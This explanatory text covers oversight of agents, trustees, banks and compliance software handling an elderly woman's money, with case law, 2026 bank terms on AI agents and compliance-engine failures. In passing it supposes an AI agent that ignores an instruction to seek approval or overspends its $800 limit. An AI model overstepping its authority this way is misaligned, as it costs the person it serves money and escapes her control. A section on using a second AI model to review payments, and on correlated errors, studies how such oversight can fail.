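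Most of the reasons for secrecy disappear when an AI agent works only for Ruth. She wrote the wishes and is the person they are meant to help, and there is no human trustee who might refuse the job because someone could read the records. She should therefore be able to see her preference file and the information behind each decision. If the same agent also worked for Claire and Daniel, it would need to keep their records apart, since one of them might have told it about an illness or a debt.

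A settlor can require trustees to explain their decisions by saying so in the trust document, even if he trusts them. Claire's father could have required a short written reason whenever the trustee refused a request for more than $10,000. Claire would then know whether to improve her business plan or call a lawyer, although the trustee might word its reasons to protect itself from a legal challenge.

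## Appointing an independent overseer

A court usually reviews a decision only afterward, often when the money has gone. Ruth can instead give a second person some power over her affairs from the start. A co-agent holds authority under the same power of attorney as Daniel. A trust protector is someone other than the trustee who can, for example, veto a sale or replace the trustee. In a directed trust, someone other than the trustee decides how to invest the money or who receives it.

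### Naming two agents

If Ruth names Daniel and Claire as co-agents, section 111 of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* lets each of them act alone unless the document says otherwise. Daniel could sell the house in the same week that Claire hired a builder to put in a stairlift. Naming Claire would therefore not limit what Daniel could do.

NCCUSL chose this default partly because banks and buyers may be reluctant to deal with only one of two named agents, and partly to discourage people from signing separate, overlapping powers of attorney. But it generally advises against naming co-agents. While Ruth has capacity, she would have to watch two people instead of one, and they might do inconsistent things with her property. After she loses capacity, they might compete for control of her and her money. She could require them to agree on everything, but then a $5,000 tax bill might go unpaid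 while Claire was abroad.

NCCUSL prefers one agent and a named successor. If Claire is Daniel's successor, she takes over only when he dies, resigns, loses capacity or otherwise cannot or will not serve. This avoids the rivalry, but Claire has no authority of her own until she takes over.

Co-agents have no duty to monitor each other. However, section 111(d) requires an agent who actually knows that another has committed or is about to commit a breach to tell the principal and, if the principal has lost capacity, to take reasonable steps to protect her. Suppose Claire learns that Daniel has spent $20,000 of Ruth's money on himself and plans to spend another $30,000 next week. If Claire does nothing, she is liable for the $30,000 she could have saved, but probably not for the $20,000 already spent. If she never looks at the bank statements and so never learns of the spending, she is not liable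 for either amount. Ruth can change this by requiring each co-agent to read the statements every month.

### Whether a protector has to watch the trustee

*Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust U/A/D March 31, 1999 v. Ponder*, a 2013 Missouri Court of Appeals case, tested whether someone with the power to remove a trustee must also monitor the trustee. A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean quadriplegic. His lawyer, J. Michael Ponder, won him a large settlement, which went into a trust designed to keep him eligible for government assistance. The trust document made Ponder the protector, with power to remove trustees and appoint new ones. Under its terms, he held this power as a fiduciary but would not be liable for anything he did in good faith.

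When the original trustees resigned in May 1999, Ponder appointed replacements who had referred clients to him. He had earned fees from those referrals and shared some of the fees with Patrick Davis, a lawyer and one of the new trustees, and with Davis's firm. The trust later alleged that Robert and his attorney told Ponder in the summer of 2000 that the trustees were spending the money improperly, and that Ponder did nothing. Ponder resigned in July 2001, after choosing his own successor.

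The trust sued Ponder and the former trustees in 2004. The other defendants settled. The trial court ruled for Ponder in 2005, but in 2009 the appeal court revived the claim and told the trial court to decide what duties he had owed. The trial court found that he had no duty to monitor the trustees, because the document gave him no power to supervise them. But he could not "simply ignore" conduct that threatened the purposes of the trust.

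According to Midpage, a legal research site, the appeal court still upheld the verdict for Ponder in 2013, mainly because the trust had no evidence that his failure to remove the trustees had cost it money. Ponder's side relied on an expert's statement that the money was gone before anyone warned him.

The difficulty of proof would arise in most cases like this. Suppose a trustee wastes $30,000 a month and the protector first hears about it after ten months, when $300,000 is gone. If the protector then does nothing for two months, the family can blame the delay for at most $60,000, and must still show that a new trustee would have stopped the spending. So a protector who waits for complaints offers little protection against fast losses, even if the law holds him to a strict duty once he knows about them.

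State law often holds protectors to a lower standard than families might expect. Under Missouri's trust statute (2021), protectors are not liable for what other fiduciaries do, and are liable for their own conduct only if someone proves a breach of duty, bad faith or reckless indifference. Chambers' *Private Wealth 2025* (2025) explains that in Texas, a protector who can only remove and appoint people may serve without being a fiduciary, provided they do not appoint themselves.

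A settlor who wants the protector to monitor the trustee has to write that duty into the trust document. The document should entitle the protector to see the accounts, and it could require the protector to read them every quarter and question any payment above $10,000. It should also bar anyone who does business with the trustee from serving as protector.

### Dividing the trustee's work

Directed trusts give more of the decisions to someone other than the trustee. The model statute is NCCUSL's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017), which 16 states had enacted by 2023, according to the D.C. Council's *Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2023* (2023). Under the act, this person is a "trust director", whatever title the trust document uses. The act does not cover a power merely to remove or appoint trustees, so it would not have settled the dispute over Ponder.

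Morley and Sitkoff (2018), who led the drafting of the act, explain it in *Making Directed Trusts Work*. The act's main principle is that responsibility goes with power. Under section 8, a director has the same fiduciary duties as a trustee in a similar position, and the trust document can reduce them only as far as it could reduce a trustee's. Under section 9, the trustee must take reasonable steps to carry out the director's instructions, and is liable for doing so only if this would amount to "willful misconduct" on the trustee's part.

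Suppose the $500,000 trust for Claire and Daniel has an investment adviser as director. The adviser tells the trust company to put $300,000 into one company's shares, which then lose half their value. Claire's claim for the $150,000 loss is against the adviser, because the trust company did not have to judge whether the purchase was prudent. But if the trust company took a month to place the order and the delay added $10,000 to the price, it could be liable for that $10,000. It must also refuse an instruction outside the adviser's powers, such as a spoken order when the trust document requires a written one.

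The act leaves courts to decide what willful misconduct means. Delaware, which pioneered the standard, defines the term as intentional wrongdoing that is malicious or meant to defraud or gain an unconscionable advantage, so even recklessness does not count. A trustee with reasonable doubt about its duty can ask a court for instructions before acting.

### When each can blame the other

Splitting the work between a trustee and a director can leave the beneficiaries with nobody to hold responsible. The trustee can say it followed the director's orders, while the director can blame the trustee for withholding information or carrying them out badly. *Fiduciary Liability and Directed Trusts* (2022) examines whether the trustee's duty to follow the director is absolute.

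Morley and Sitkoff consider a director who orders the trustee to sell trust property cheaply to the director's own spouse. Read literally, statutes in Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota would protect the trustee even if it knew that the sale was a breach of duty. South Dakota also relieves the trustee of any obligation to evaluate a director's instructions about distributions.

Supporters of these statutes argue that the beneficiary loses nothing, because the settlor could have made the director the only trustee, leaving the beneficiary just one person to sue. That is fair where the director owes a trustee's full duties. It fails in Delaware, where a trust document can free the director from all fiduciary duty. In 2017 a Delaware court dismissed a complaint against a director for that reason. The trustee in such a trust is liable only for willful misconduct, so a careless decision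 may leave the beneficiary with no claim against either.

Under the uniform act, the director has a trustee's duties and the trustee must also avoid willful misconduct, so in principle the beneficiary gains some protection. The drafters doubted that judges would accept a trustee with no duty. In *Rollins v. Branch Banking & Trust* (2002), a Virginia court did not hold a trustee liable for failing to question a director's undiversified investments, but did hold it liable for not warning the beneficiaries about them.

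The act rejects that duty to warn. Section 10 requires trustees and directors to share information reasonably related to both their jobs, but under section 11 neither has to monitor the other or tell the beneficiaries that it would have acted differently. The trust company would still send Claire its ordinary reports, so she could see that 60 percent of the money was in one company, but nobody would have to tell her that this was dangerous.

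A directed trust therefore divides the work between specialists without making either of them an overseer. This suits a family that wants its own adviser to handle the investments and a trust company to do the paperwork, but a family worried about dishonesty or bad judgment needs someone whose job includes checking the specialists' work.

### A veto over the sale of Ruth's house

Suppose Ruth puts her $400,000 house into a trust with Daniel as trustee. The document says he may not sell it without written approval from Helen, a retired surveyor who will inherit nothing. Under the uniform act, Daniel must get her approval, and Helen must make her decision with the care and loyalty required of a trustee.

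If Daniel wants to sell to a friend for $300,000, Helen can ask for a valuation and refuse, which saves Ruth $100,000. She can also ask whether Ruth wanted to stay. But a veto over sales doesn't stop Daniel from mortgaging the house or renting it to the same friend for $200 a month, so the clause should cover loans and leases too.

The veto can also spoil a good sale. A buyer might offer the full $400,000 but want an answer within a week. If Helen takes three weeks, the buyer may leave, and the next offer may be $385,000, a loss of $15,000 for Ruth. At these figures, stopping one bad sale would make up for losing six good buyers. The same delay would be harder to justify for a $200 repair.

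If Helen is in the hospital and cannot answer, Daniel cannot sell. Texas law protects a trustee who asked for a required consent and did not get it, unless the trustee committed willful misconduct or gross negligence, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026). Missouri's trust statute (2013) has a similar rule, with exceptions for bad faith and reckless indifference. These rules protect Daniel but leave Ruth with an unsold house. She may have no claim against Helen either, if Helen was too ill to reply.

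This might not matter for a while, because Ruth's savings could pay for about ten years in a care home. But if she had stayed at home with full-time care for almost four years, she would need the money from the house within months.

The McLean trust let the protector name a successor to take over if the protector died, resigned or became incapacitated. That would not help if Helen were healthy but traveling without a phone. Ruth could add a rule that a request passes to a named deputy if Helen has not replied in ten working days. Treating silence as approval would be quicker, but Daniel could then wait to ask until Helen was on vacation.

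### A human or a second AI model

An AI agent can work under a similar veto. For example, it can prepare a payment that the bank releases only after a reviewer approves it. The bank has to enforce this requirement because the agent may not follow an instruction to get approval first. The reviewer can be a person, such as Claire, or a second AI model.

If the AI agent made 200 payments a month and each took Claire two minutes to check, she would spend almost seven hours on them, and she would probably start approving them without reading them. She could manage to review the few each month that went to new recipients or were above $1,000. A second model could check all 200 in minutes at any hour, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent.

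*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often this happens. For multiple-choice questions, its main measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so agreement on right answers doesn't count. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

The study found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the best reviewer available may share more of the agent's mistakes. The study acknowledges that this may be partly because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those. It also used multiple-choice questions rather than household bills, so the results suggest a risk but don't measure it for payments.

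The chance that a mistake gets through depends on how often the reviewer misses *what the agent has already missed*:

chance that both miss = chance that the agent misses × chance that the reviewer misses what the agent missed

Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 fake invoices to households that use the same AI agent, and the agent accepts 100 of them. Three possible reviewers then check those 100.

| Reviewer | Share of all 1,000 fakes it would miss | Fakes it misses among the agent's 100 |
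|---|---|---|
| A model whose errors are unrelated to the agent's | 10 percent | 10 |
| A model much like the agent | 10 percent | 60 |
| A person whose errors are unrelated to the agent's | 20 percent | 20 |

The person is the least accurate reviewer overall, but stops 80 of these fakes, while the similar model stops 40. Adding two more copies of the similar model might reduce the number missed from 60 to 50, because most fakes that fooled one copy would fool the others.

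Human overseers can also lose their independence by relying on the agent's summary. If Claire sees only "roof repair, usual builder, $5,000", she will probably approve a fake invoice that fooled the agent. She needs to see the invoice and the bank account number, and she should call the builder on a number she already has. A reviewing model would also do better with information that the agent did not supply, such as the bank's record of who owns the account.

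Ponder's referral fees also have a parallel here, because a provider that earns commission from a seller has a reason to supply a reviewer that overlooks overpriced purchases from that seller. Using a reviewer from another company removes that conflict, unless that company takes commission too. The reviewer may also share fewer errors with the agent. Ruth's contracts should specify which company pays if both models approve a fake invoice, because otherwise each provider can blame the other.

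A bank or provider can measure how independent a reviewer is of the agent before relying on it. The bank or provider sends the agent fake invoices in a test account, then gives the reviewer only those the agent accepts. If the reviewer catches 95 percent of fakes in general but only 30 percent of these, the 30 percent better indicates how much protection the reviewer adds.

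## Getting banks and other third parties to accept the agent

Even a carefully written power of attorney doesn't help Ruth if her bank turns Daniel away. Suppose he asks it to send $20,000 from her account to a care home. If his document is forged, or gives him less authority than he claims, the bank may have to repay Ruth. The bank earns almost nothing from the transfer, so refusing is safer. But then the care home goes unpaid, and the family may need the court guardianship that Ruth signed the document to avoid.

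### Actual and apparent authority

An agent can bind a principal through actual or apparent authority. Daniel has actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believes Ruth wants him to do, based on what she has written, said or done. He has apparent authority when Ruth's own words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that he may act for her.

Suppose Ruth tells her broker that Daniel handles her investments, then privately tells Daniel to sell no more than $10,000 of shares. He sells $30,000 of shares. He has no actual authority to sell the last $20,000, but the broker doesn't know about the limit, so the whole sale binds Ruth. She can claim against Daniel for disobeying her. The rule makes sense because she could have prevented the problem by telling the broker about the limit.

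Daniel cannot create apparent authority by himself. If he forges a power of attorney, Ruth has done nothing to mislead the bank, and the bank would ordinarily bear the loss. A teller cannot easily distinguish a good forgery from a genuine document, so a cautious bank has a reason to reject both.

In the 2002 survey of lawyers that NCCUSL cites, 63 percent reported occasional difficulty getting powers of attorney accepted, and 17 percent reported frequent difficulty. The survey predates the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, so it is not evidence of whether the Act's solution works.

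### What the bank may rely on

Section 119 of the act moves most of the risk away from the bank. It covers any power of attorney that a notary or similar official appears to have verified. A bank that accepts the document in good faith may treat it as genuine, still in force and properly used, unless the bank actually knows otherwise. This protects the bank even if someone forged Ruth's signature.

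Actual knowledge is a narrow test, because under section 119(f) only the knowledge of the employee handling the transaction counts. If Claire warns one branch that Daniel is taking their mother's money, and a teller at another branch who hasn't heard the warning makes the transfer, the bank can still rely on the power of attorney.

A bank with doubts can ask Daniel for three things:

- a certification, under penalty of perjury, of facts such as whether Ruth is alive and whether his authority has ended;
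- an English translation, if any of the document is in another language;
- a lawyer's opinion on a legal question, if the bank explains in writing why it needs one.

Ruth pays for the translation or opinion if the bank asks within seven business days. The certification costs almost nothing, but it depends on Daniel's honesty. A son who would forge a power of attorney might also lie in the certification, although he would then risk prosecution for perjury too.

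### When the bank must accept

Section 120 gives the bank seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of the three items. If Daniel presents it on Monday, March 1, the bank has until Wednesday, March 10. If he delivers a certification on Friday, March 12, the bank has five more business days, until March 19. A tax bill due on March 5 could therefore go unpaid without anyone breaking the law. Ruth can avoid this by taking Daniel to the bank while she is well and having it accept the document then.

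The bank is not allowed to require its own form for authority that the document already grants. Each state chooses whether these rules cover all notarized powers of attorney or only those on the statutory form and certain military ones. In a state that chose the narrower coverage, Ruth has a good reason to use the statutory form.

The bank may still refuse if:

- it would not have to carry out the transaction for Ruth herself in the same circumstances;
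- the transaction would be inconsistent with federal law;
- it actually knows that the power or Daniel's authority has ended;
- Daniel refuses to supply an item it has requested;
- it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or does not authorize the act;
- it has reported to adult protective services a good-faith belief that Daniel, or someone working with him, may be abusing or exploiting Ruth, or knows that someone else has made such a report.

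The exception for good-faith belief is broad because good faith requires only honesty. A bank employee who honestly misreads the document may refuse it, even after receiving a lawyer's opinion. The penalties for an unjustified refusal are modest. A court can order the bank to accept the power and pay the reasonable legal fees of the case. If the refusal made Ruth's tax payment late and cost her a $250 penalty, section 120 would not make the bank reimburse her for it, though another law might.

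Trustees have a similar way to prove their authority. Under section 1013 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee can give a bank a short certification stating that the trust exists, who the trustee is and what powers the trustee has, without revealing who will inherit. Section 1012 protects people who deal with a trustee in good faith and for value, without knowing that the trustee is exceeding or misusing those powers.

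### Who pays for easier acceptance

NCCUSL presents sections 119 and 120 as an exchange in which banks and others must accept the agent's authority and, in return, need not investigate the agent. This leaves principals with the risk of abuse. If Daniel uses the power to send $15,000 to his own account and the bank suspects nothing, Ruth's claim is against Daniel, who may already have spent the money. The act tries to prevent such abuse through express authorization, fiduciary duties and court review, but none of these stops the transfer when Daniel requests it.

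The exchange is reasonable if most agents are honest and the alternative is guardianship, but it could include better checks. In England and Wales, a lasting power takes effect only after the Office of the Public Guardian registers it, and agents can give a bank a code to view many registered powers online. These checks make forgery harder to hide, but the bank still cannot tell whether a particular payment is in Ruth's interests.

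### When an AI agent logs in as Ruth

A bank that reads Daniel's power of attorney can see that he is acting for Ruth and what he may do. When an AI agent uses Ruth's password, the bank can see neither, because it can't tell such an agent from the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). If Ruth has told the agent to pay only bills under $500, the bank doesn't know about that limit, just as the broker didn't know about Daniel's.

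US payment law mostly leaves the resulting loss with the customer. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes three sets of rules, and how the agent pays determines which set applies. Suppose Ruth gives an AI agent her account or card details and tells it to spend no more than $800 on a mattress, but it spends $1,400.

| Payment | Main rule | Who probably bears the extra $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or electronic transfer from a personal account | Regulation E | Ruth, because she supplied the credentials |
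| Credit card | Regulation Z | Ruth, if the AI agent had apparent authority; the shop, if she successfully disputes the goods |
| Wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Ruth, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

Regulation E treats the transfer as authorized even though the agent exceeded its instructions, unless Ruth had already told the bank that the agent's permission had ended. Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. But Ruth may dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, though not one she merely regrets. If she wins, the shop usually bears the loss. A credit card is therefore the safest of the three for an AI agent's shopping.

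Wire transfers are the most dangerous. Under Citi's online user agreement (Citi, 2026), customers agree that the bank's security procedures are commercially reasonable. These procedures check whether the customer authorized a transfer, but they are not meant to catch mistakes in it. If the name and account number do not match, the receiving bank may pay whoever holds the account with that number, and the payment may be final. An AI agent that got one digit wrong could send Ruth's money to a stranger.

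### The terms that banks added in 2026

In November 2026, Citi added a section to its agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized, even actions that conflict with the customer's instructions. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides, so who bears the loss from the same mistake may depend on whether Citi provided the tool that made it.

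Other banks have written similar rules:

- Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) explains that, from November 24, the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as the customer's own. Realtid's *Bankerna* adds that customers must keep proof of withdrawing an agent's permission and remain liable until they notify the bank.
- Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* makes customers responsible for payments by any third party with whom they share a password, even if that party "exceeds your authorization". This clause does not mention AI, but the bank warned customers about AI agents in November.
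- PNC's agreement, effective in December, bars outside agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

A bank's contract may not settle every dispute. Suppose Ruth gives her Citi password to an AI agent, and thieves steal it from the agent's provider and transfer $3,000. Citi's terms treat the transfer as authorized by Ruth. Under Regulation E she has a good argument that it was not, because she gave her password to the provider, not the thieves. The federal statute behind the regulation does not let consumers waive its protections. Mondaq's summary calls the division of risk between users and banks largely settled, but the National Law Review reports that regulators think the law may need clarifying. The rule is clearer when an agent exceeds its instructions than when a thief steals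 a password from the agent's provider.

### Risk without a right to be accepted

These terms are worse for Ruth than a power of attorney. She bears the risk of the AI agent's mistakes, but the bank has no duty to accept the agent. Citi may block an agent at any time without notice. In October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citi said they would keep outside agents from logging in or moving money. Schwab was already blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money. Wells Fargo allows AI agents at the customer's risk.

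The banks have good security reasons for not accepting AI agents. An agent that logs in with a customer's password undermines checks meant to confirm that the customer is present, and criminals already run phishing campaigns with fake agents. But the National Law Review describes a commercial motive too. Checking accounts pay about 0.1 percent on average, while alternatives pay 3.3 to 5 percent. Ruth's $20,000 earns $20 a year at 0.1 percent and would earn $660 at 3.3 percent. An AI agent could move the money for her automatically. One estimate is that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

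Section 120 helps separate these motives by listing the acceptable reasons for refusing a human agent, which do not include losing a low-interest deposit. A similar rule for AI agents could let a bank refuse software that hides its identity or cannot prove the limits of its authority, but not refuse software just because it moves savings to a better account. The perjury certification would need a substitute, since software cannot be prosecuted. The provider could sign instead and accept liability if its statement about the agent's identity or permissions were false.

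### Letting others recognize the AI agent

Such a rule would work only if banks and shops could recognize the agent and check its authority. According to Mondaq's summary, Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on agent payments, partly to make users define precisely what they are delegating. Visa requires the company that enables the payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the delegation and keep records. If Ruth sets an $800 limit for the mattress, the payment system should stop the $1,400 purchase.

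As with the substitute toner, a purchase can pass every check and still not be what the user meant. Mondaq's summary gives the example of a flight booking that allows one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The payment may be valid between the user and the bank, yet the user can still claim that the provider exceeded its authority. No statute resolves that dispute, so a court would have to look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. Some shops try to avoid such disputes. Target, for example, treats purchases through AI agents as authorized by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

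Common standards would let a bank check agents from many providers in the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agent identity, in February 2026. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would let a company recognize when a personal AI agent is acting for a customer. Besides identifying the agent, the bank needs a current statement of the agent's powers, such as the signed delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose. Like a certification of trust, this statement could leave out Ruth's private instructions.

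As a limited alternative, banks already let customers share balances and other data through an approved connection that doesn't allow the software to move money. The technology investor David Sacks calls read-only access a sensible interim step, but he wants banks to support agents whose access users can easily grant, limit and revoke (The Blaze, *Banks warn customers*, 2026). Federal rules on data sharing remain unsettled. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data with third parties that a customer authorizes, but a court blocked enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026, but the questions of fees and who counts as a customer's representative are still open.

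### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop may also want to keep out an agent that its customer has authorized. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 because Perplexity's Comet browser could shop inside customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court temporarily suspended the order. Neither ruling settled whether a customer's permission is enough.

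Perplexity's strongest comparison is with a person who shops for someone else. If Ruth may buy a kettle on Amazon, it seems odd that she may not have a helper buy it for her. Amazon can answer that it sets the terms of access to its site, and that automated visitors create security problems that a human helper does not.

Power-of-attorney law might not help Perplexity. Under section 120, a business may refuse an agent if it could refuse the principal the same transaction. A shop can usually choose whether to sell Ruth a kettle, so it could turn Daniel away. A bank that already holds her money has less freedom, because it owes her that money and normally has to follow her valid instructions to pay it out. The case for requiring businesses to accept AI agents is therefore stronger for Ruth's bank than for Amazon.

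## Checking trades before they are made

Ruth's broker knows who may place orders for her, but an authorized order can still break her rules. Investment firms therefore check each order against the client's limits before it reaches the market, using software called a pre-trade compliance engine. The limits come from documents such as Ruth's investment policy statement.

That statement bans shares in single companies. Suppose Ruth replaces the ban with a limit of 5 percent of the portfolio in any one issuer, meaning the company or government that issues a share or bond. On her $600,000 portfolio, the limit is $30,000. Her manager then buys $27,000 of shares in a food company for her.

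### From a sentence to a rule

Someone has to interpret Ruth's limit before anyone can code it, even though it looks precise. It could apply only when the manager buys, or at all times. Bonds issued by the food company or its subsidiaries might count along with the company's shares. If Ruth also has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 1 percent of its money in the company, she indirectly owns another $1,000 of it, which might count too. The manager should settle these points with Ruth, because otherwise a programmer will decide them.

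The coded rule might add up the value of all the portfolio's holdings issued by the company and its subsidiaries, then divide by the value of the whole portfolio. The engine therefore needs data on who issued each security. Other rules depend on whether a security is a share or a bond, or on its credit rating. Firms get much of this information from outside data providers.

The firm then tests the rule. Acuity Knowledge Partners, which sells guideline monitoring services, recommends using test trades and model portfolios. Some test trades should break the rule, to check that the engine blocks them. Suppose a programmer enters a 5 percent limit as "5" but the engine records holdings as decimals. A holding of 5.33 percent becomes 0.0533, far below 5, so every order passes. One forbidden test trade would expose the mistake. Acuity also describes a coding error in August 2024 that led a US portfolio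 to break a 5 percent limit on securities rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade band.

Some clauses are hard to code, and the industry calls them "non-codeable guidelines". A firm can translate "high quality" into "rated A or better", but the engine then checks the rating agency's opinion, which may be out of date. Ruth's ban on speculative derivatives depends on why the manager buys one, and the order doesn't include the reason. Whether an investment is "suitable" depends on her spending, health and other savings. A firm can code warning signs, such as the use of any derivative, and send orders that trigger them to a person. It shouldn't treat an order as suitable just because it passed the rules that were easy to code.

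### Testing an order

The engine calculates what Ruth would hold if the order went through. The purchases in this table use cash already in the portfolio, so they do not change its total value.

| Event | Holding in the food company | Share of portfolio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $27,000 | 4.5 percent | Within the limit |
| Order for $5,000 | $32,000 | 5.33 percent | Block |
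| First order for $2,500 | $29,500 | 4.92 percent | Pass |
| Second order for $2,500, ignoring the first | $29,500 | 4.92 percent | Pass, wrongly |
| Second order for $2,500, counting the first | $32,000 | 5.33 percent | Block |

The engine has to count pending orders as well as completed trades. Otherwise, a manager who sends the second of the two small orders before the first has gone through can break the limit by accident. Rules on algorithmic trading reproduced by Better Regulation require firms to count each order toward their trading limits as soon as they send it to a trading venue. American rules on brokers' credit and capital limits are more flexible. According to WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), brokers may in appropriate cases use reasonable models to discount orders that have not yet gone through.

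For Ruth's limit, the cautious method is to count pending purchases in full and ignore pending sales. If the engine counted a pending $5,000 sale, it could allow a $5,000 purchase that would put her over the limit if the sale failed. However, the cautious method will sometimes block a harmless order.

### Warnings and overrides

An engine can also warn about an order without rejecting it. Ruth's manager might set a warning at 4.75 percent, or $28,500. A $2,000 purchase would take the holding to $29,000, so someone would have to confirm the order before it went ahead. Traders call this a "soft block". *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, recommends training traders on when to release such orders.

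Even a strict block needs an override, because the data may be wrong. If a faulty price feed valued Ruth's portfolio at $60,000, the engine would block almost every purchase. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, part of the UK's rules on algorithmic trading, lets a firm submit an order that its risk controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorize it.

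These rules protect the firm's own risk limits, but the same approach would suit a client's limits, with an added rule about who can permit a breach. A compliance officer can correct a false alarm, but if the purchase really would take Ruth to 5.33 percent, only Ruth, or Daniel acting within his authority, should be able to permit it.

### A changed label at Western Asset

In January 2007 Western Asset Management, a California investment firm, began buying certificates that were off limits to retirement plans covered by ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. According to JD Supra's *SEC and DOL Reach $21 Million Settlement with Adviser*, the firm's compliance engine at first classified the certificates as asset-backed securities and treated them as ineligible for these plans. The day after the first purchase, a compliance officer followed up an exception report from the overnight check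 and had the classification changed to "corporate debt". The engine then automatically treated the certificates as permitted.

Compliance staff had relied on outside data providers and the firm's traders to classify new securities and had not independently reviewed the offering documents, which stated the ban. Western Asset bought more than $90 million of the certificates for 99 ERISA clients.

A former client pointed out the problem in October 2008. Western Asset did a keyword search of its clients' guidelines for relevant bans, but the search missed guidelines covering two accounts. The firm sold the certificates in 2009 at much lower prices and did not tell the ERISA clients about the mistake until August 2010. Without admitting or denying the findings, it agreed to pay the clients about $10 million and to pay a further $2 million in penalties.

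The SEC (2014) called the cause a coding error. The US Department of Labor's *US Labor Department and Securities and Exchange Commission reach combined $21M* stated more harshly that the firm's system had recognized the ban and the firm "overrode the system". Both descriptions fit, because changing the label had the effect of an override without looking like one. The change also went further than overriding one trade, because it allowed later purchases for every ERISA client. A firm can guard against this by requiring a second person to read the offering document before anyone makes a forbidden security eligible.

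Keyword searches may become less common. According to EY, investment firms now use machine learning to read client agreements and extract the rules. The software could find a ban that uses unexpected words, but it could also miss one. A firm can measure how often it misses limits by running it on agreements whose limits its lawyers have already listed.

An engine also needs the client's account for each order, because it cannot apply Ruth's 5 percent limit without it. In June 2026 Western Asset agreed to pay a $100 million penalty in another case, again without admitting or denying the findings. AltsWire's *Western Asset Management to Pay $100M SEC Penalty Over Cherry-Picking Scheme* reports the SEC's finding that a manager named Leech began placing trades at about 5 a.m. but assigned most of them to portfolios after 3 p.m., when he could see how prices had moved and choose who got the better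 trades. A criminal case against him is pending. Requiring the account to be named before the order goes out would make this kind of favoritism much harder.

### Breaches without a trade

Ruth can go over her limit even if nobody trades. If the food company's shares rise 15 percent and nothing else changes, her holding grows to $31,050 in a portfolio of $604,050, or 5.14 percent. This is called a passive breach, whereas a breach caused by a trade is called active. A withdrawal can also cause a passive breach. If she held $29,500 of the shares and took out $24,000 in cash, the holding would rise from 4.92 to 5.12 percent of her portfolio.

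Firms also test whole portfolios after trading, often overnight, to catch passive breaches. These tests can also find active breaches that the pre-trade check missed because of a wrong price or classification.

Ruth's statement should specify what happens when a price rise takes the holding above 5 percent. Selling $847.50 of the shares would bring it back to exactly 5 percent, but another small price rise would put it over again. She might instead ban further purchases while the holding is above 5 percent, require the manager to tell her within five working days, and allow the manager 60 days to sell the excess or get her written consent.

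Allowing time matters most when many investors have to sell together. During the financial crisis, rating downgrades made some mortgage securities ineligible for certain Western Asset clients, and the firm had to sell them in a falling market. It thought the prices were too low, so it arranged for dealers to buy the securities and resell them to other clients. The SEC found that the pricing gave the buyers all the savings from avoiding the open market and cost the sellers about $6.2 million. An engine that tested each order separately might not have detected that the sales and purchases were linked.

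### Errors in the software that chooses the trades

AXA Rosenberg managed portfolios with a computer model that made investment decisions largely without human interaction. One part, the risk model, estimated risks, including those shared by a whole industry, and another part, the optimizer, used the estimates to build portfolios. In April 2007 two programmers linked a new version of the risk model to the optimizer and mistakenly left some figures as decimals and others as percentages. A 20 percent risk written as 0.2, for example, would count as a hundred times smaller than the same risk written as 20. The optimizer therefore gave too little weight to industry and other shared risks.

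Nobody had independently checked the programmers' code, and simulations did not reveal the error. An employee found it in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) found that Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told staff to keep quiet about it and wait until the next version of the model to fix it.

Clients were already complaining that they had too much money in some industries, so a London team that reported to the chief investment officer had begun testing the model. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in September staff who knew about it admitted it to them. Clients learned of it only in April 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) put the losses at $216,806,864 across 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios. The firm repaid about $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty,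 according to NYU's *AXA Rosenberg Group LLC*. Rosenberg himself paid $2.5 million and was barred from the industry.

An issuer limit would not have stopped this kind of loss. If Ruth's manager put 5 percent of her portfolio into each of six airlines, every purchase would pass, yet the entire 30 percent she holds in shares would be in one industry. A separate industry limit would block some of those purchases, provided the engine calculated the industry total from her actual holdings rather than relying on the faulty model.

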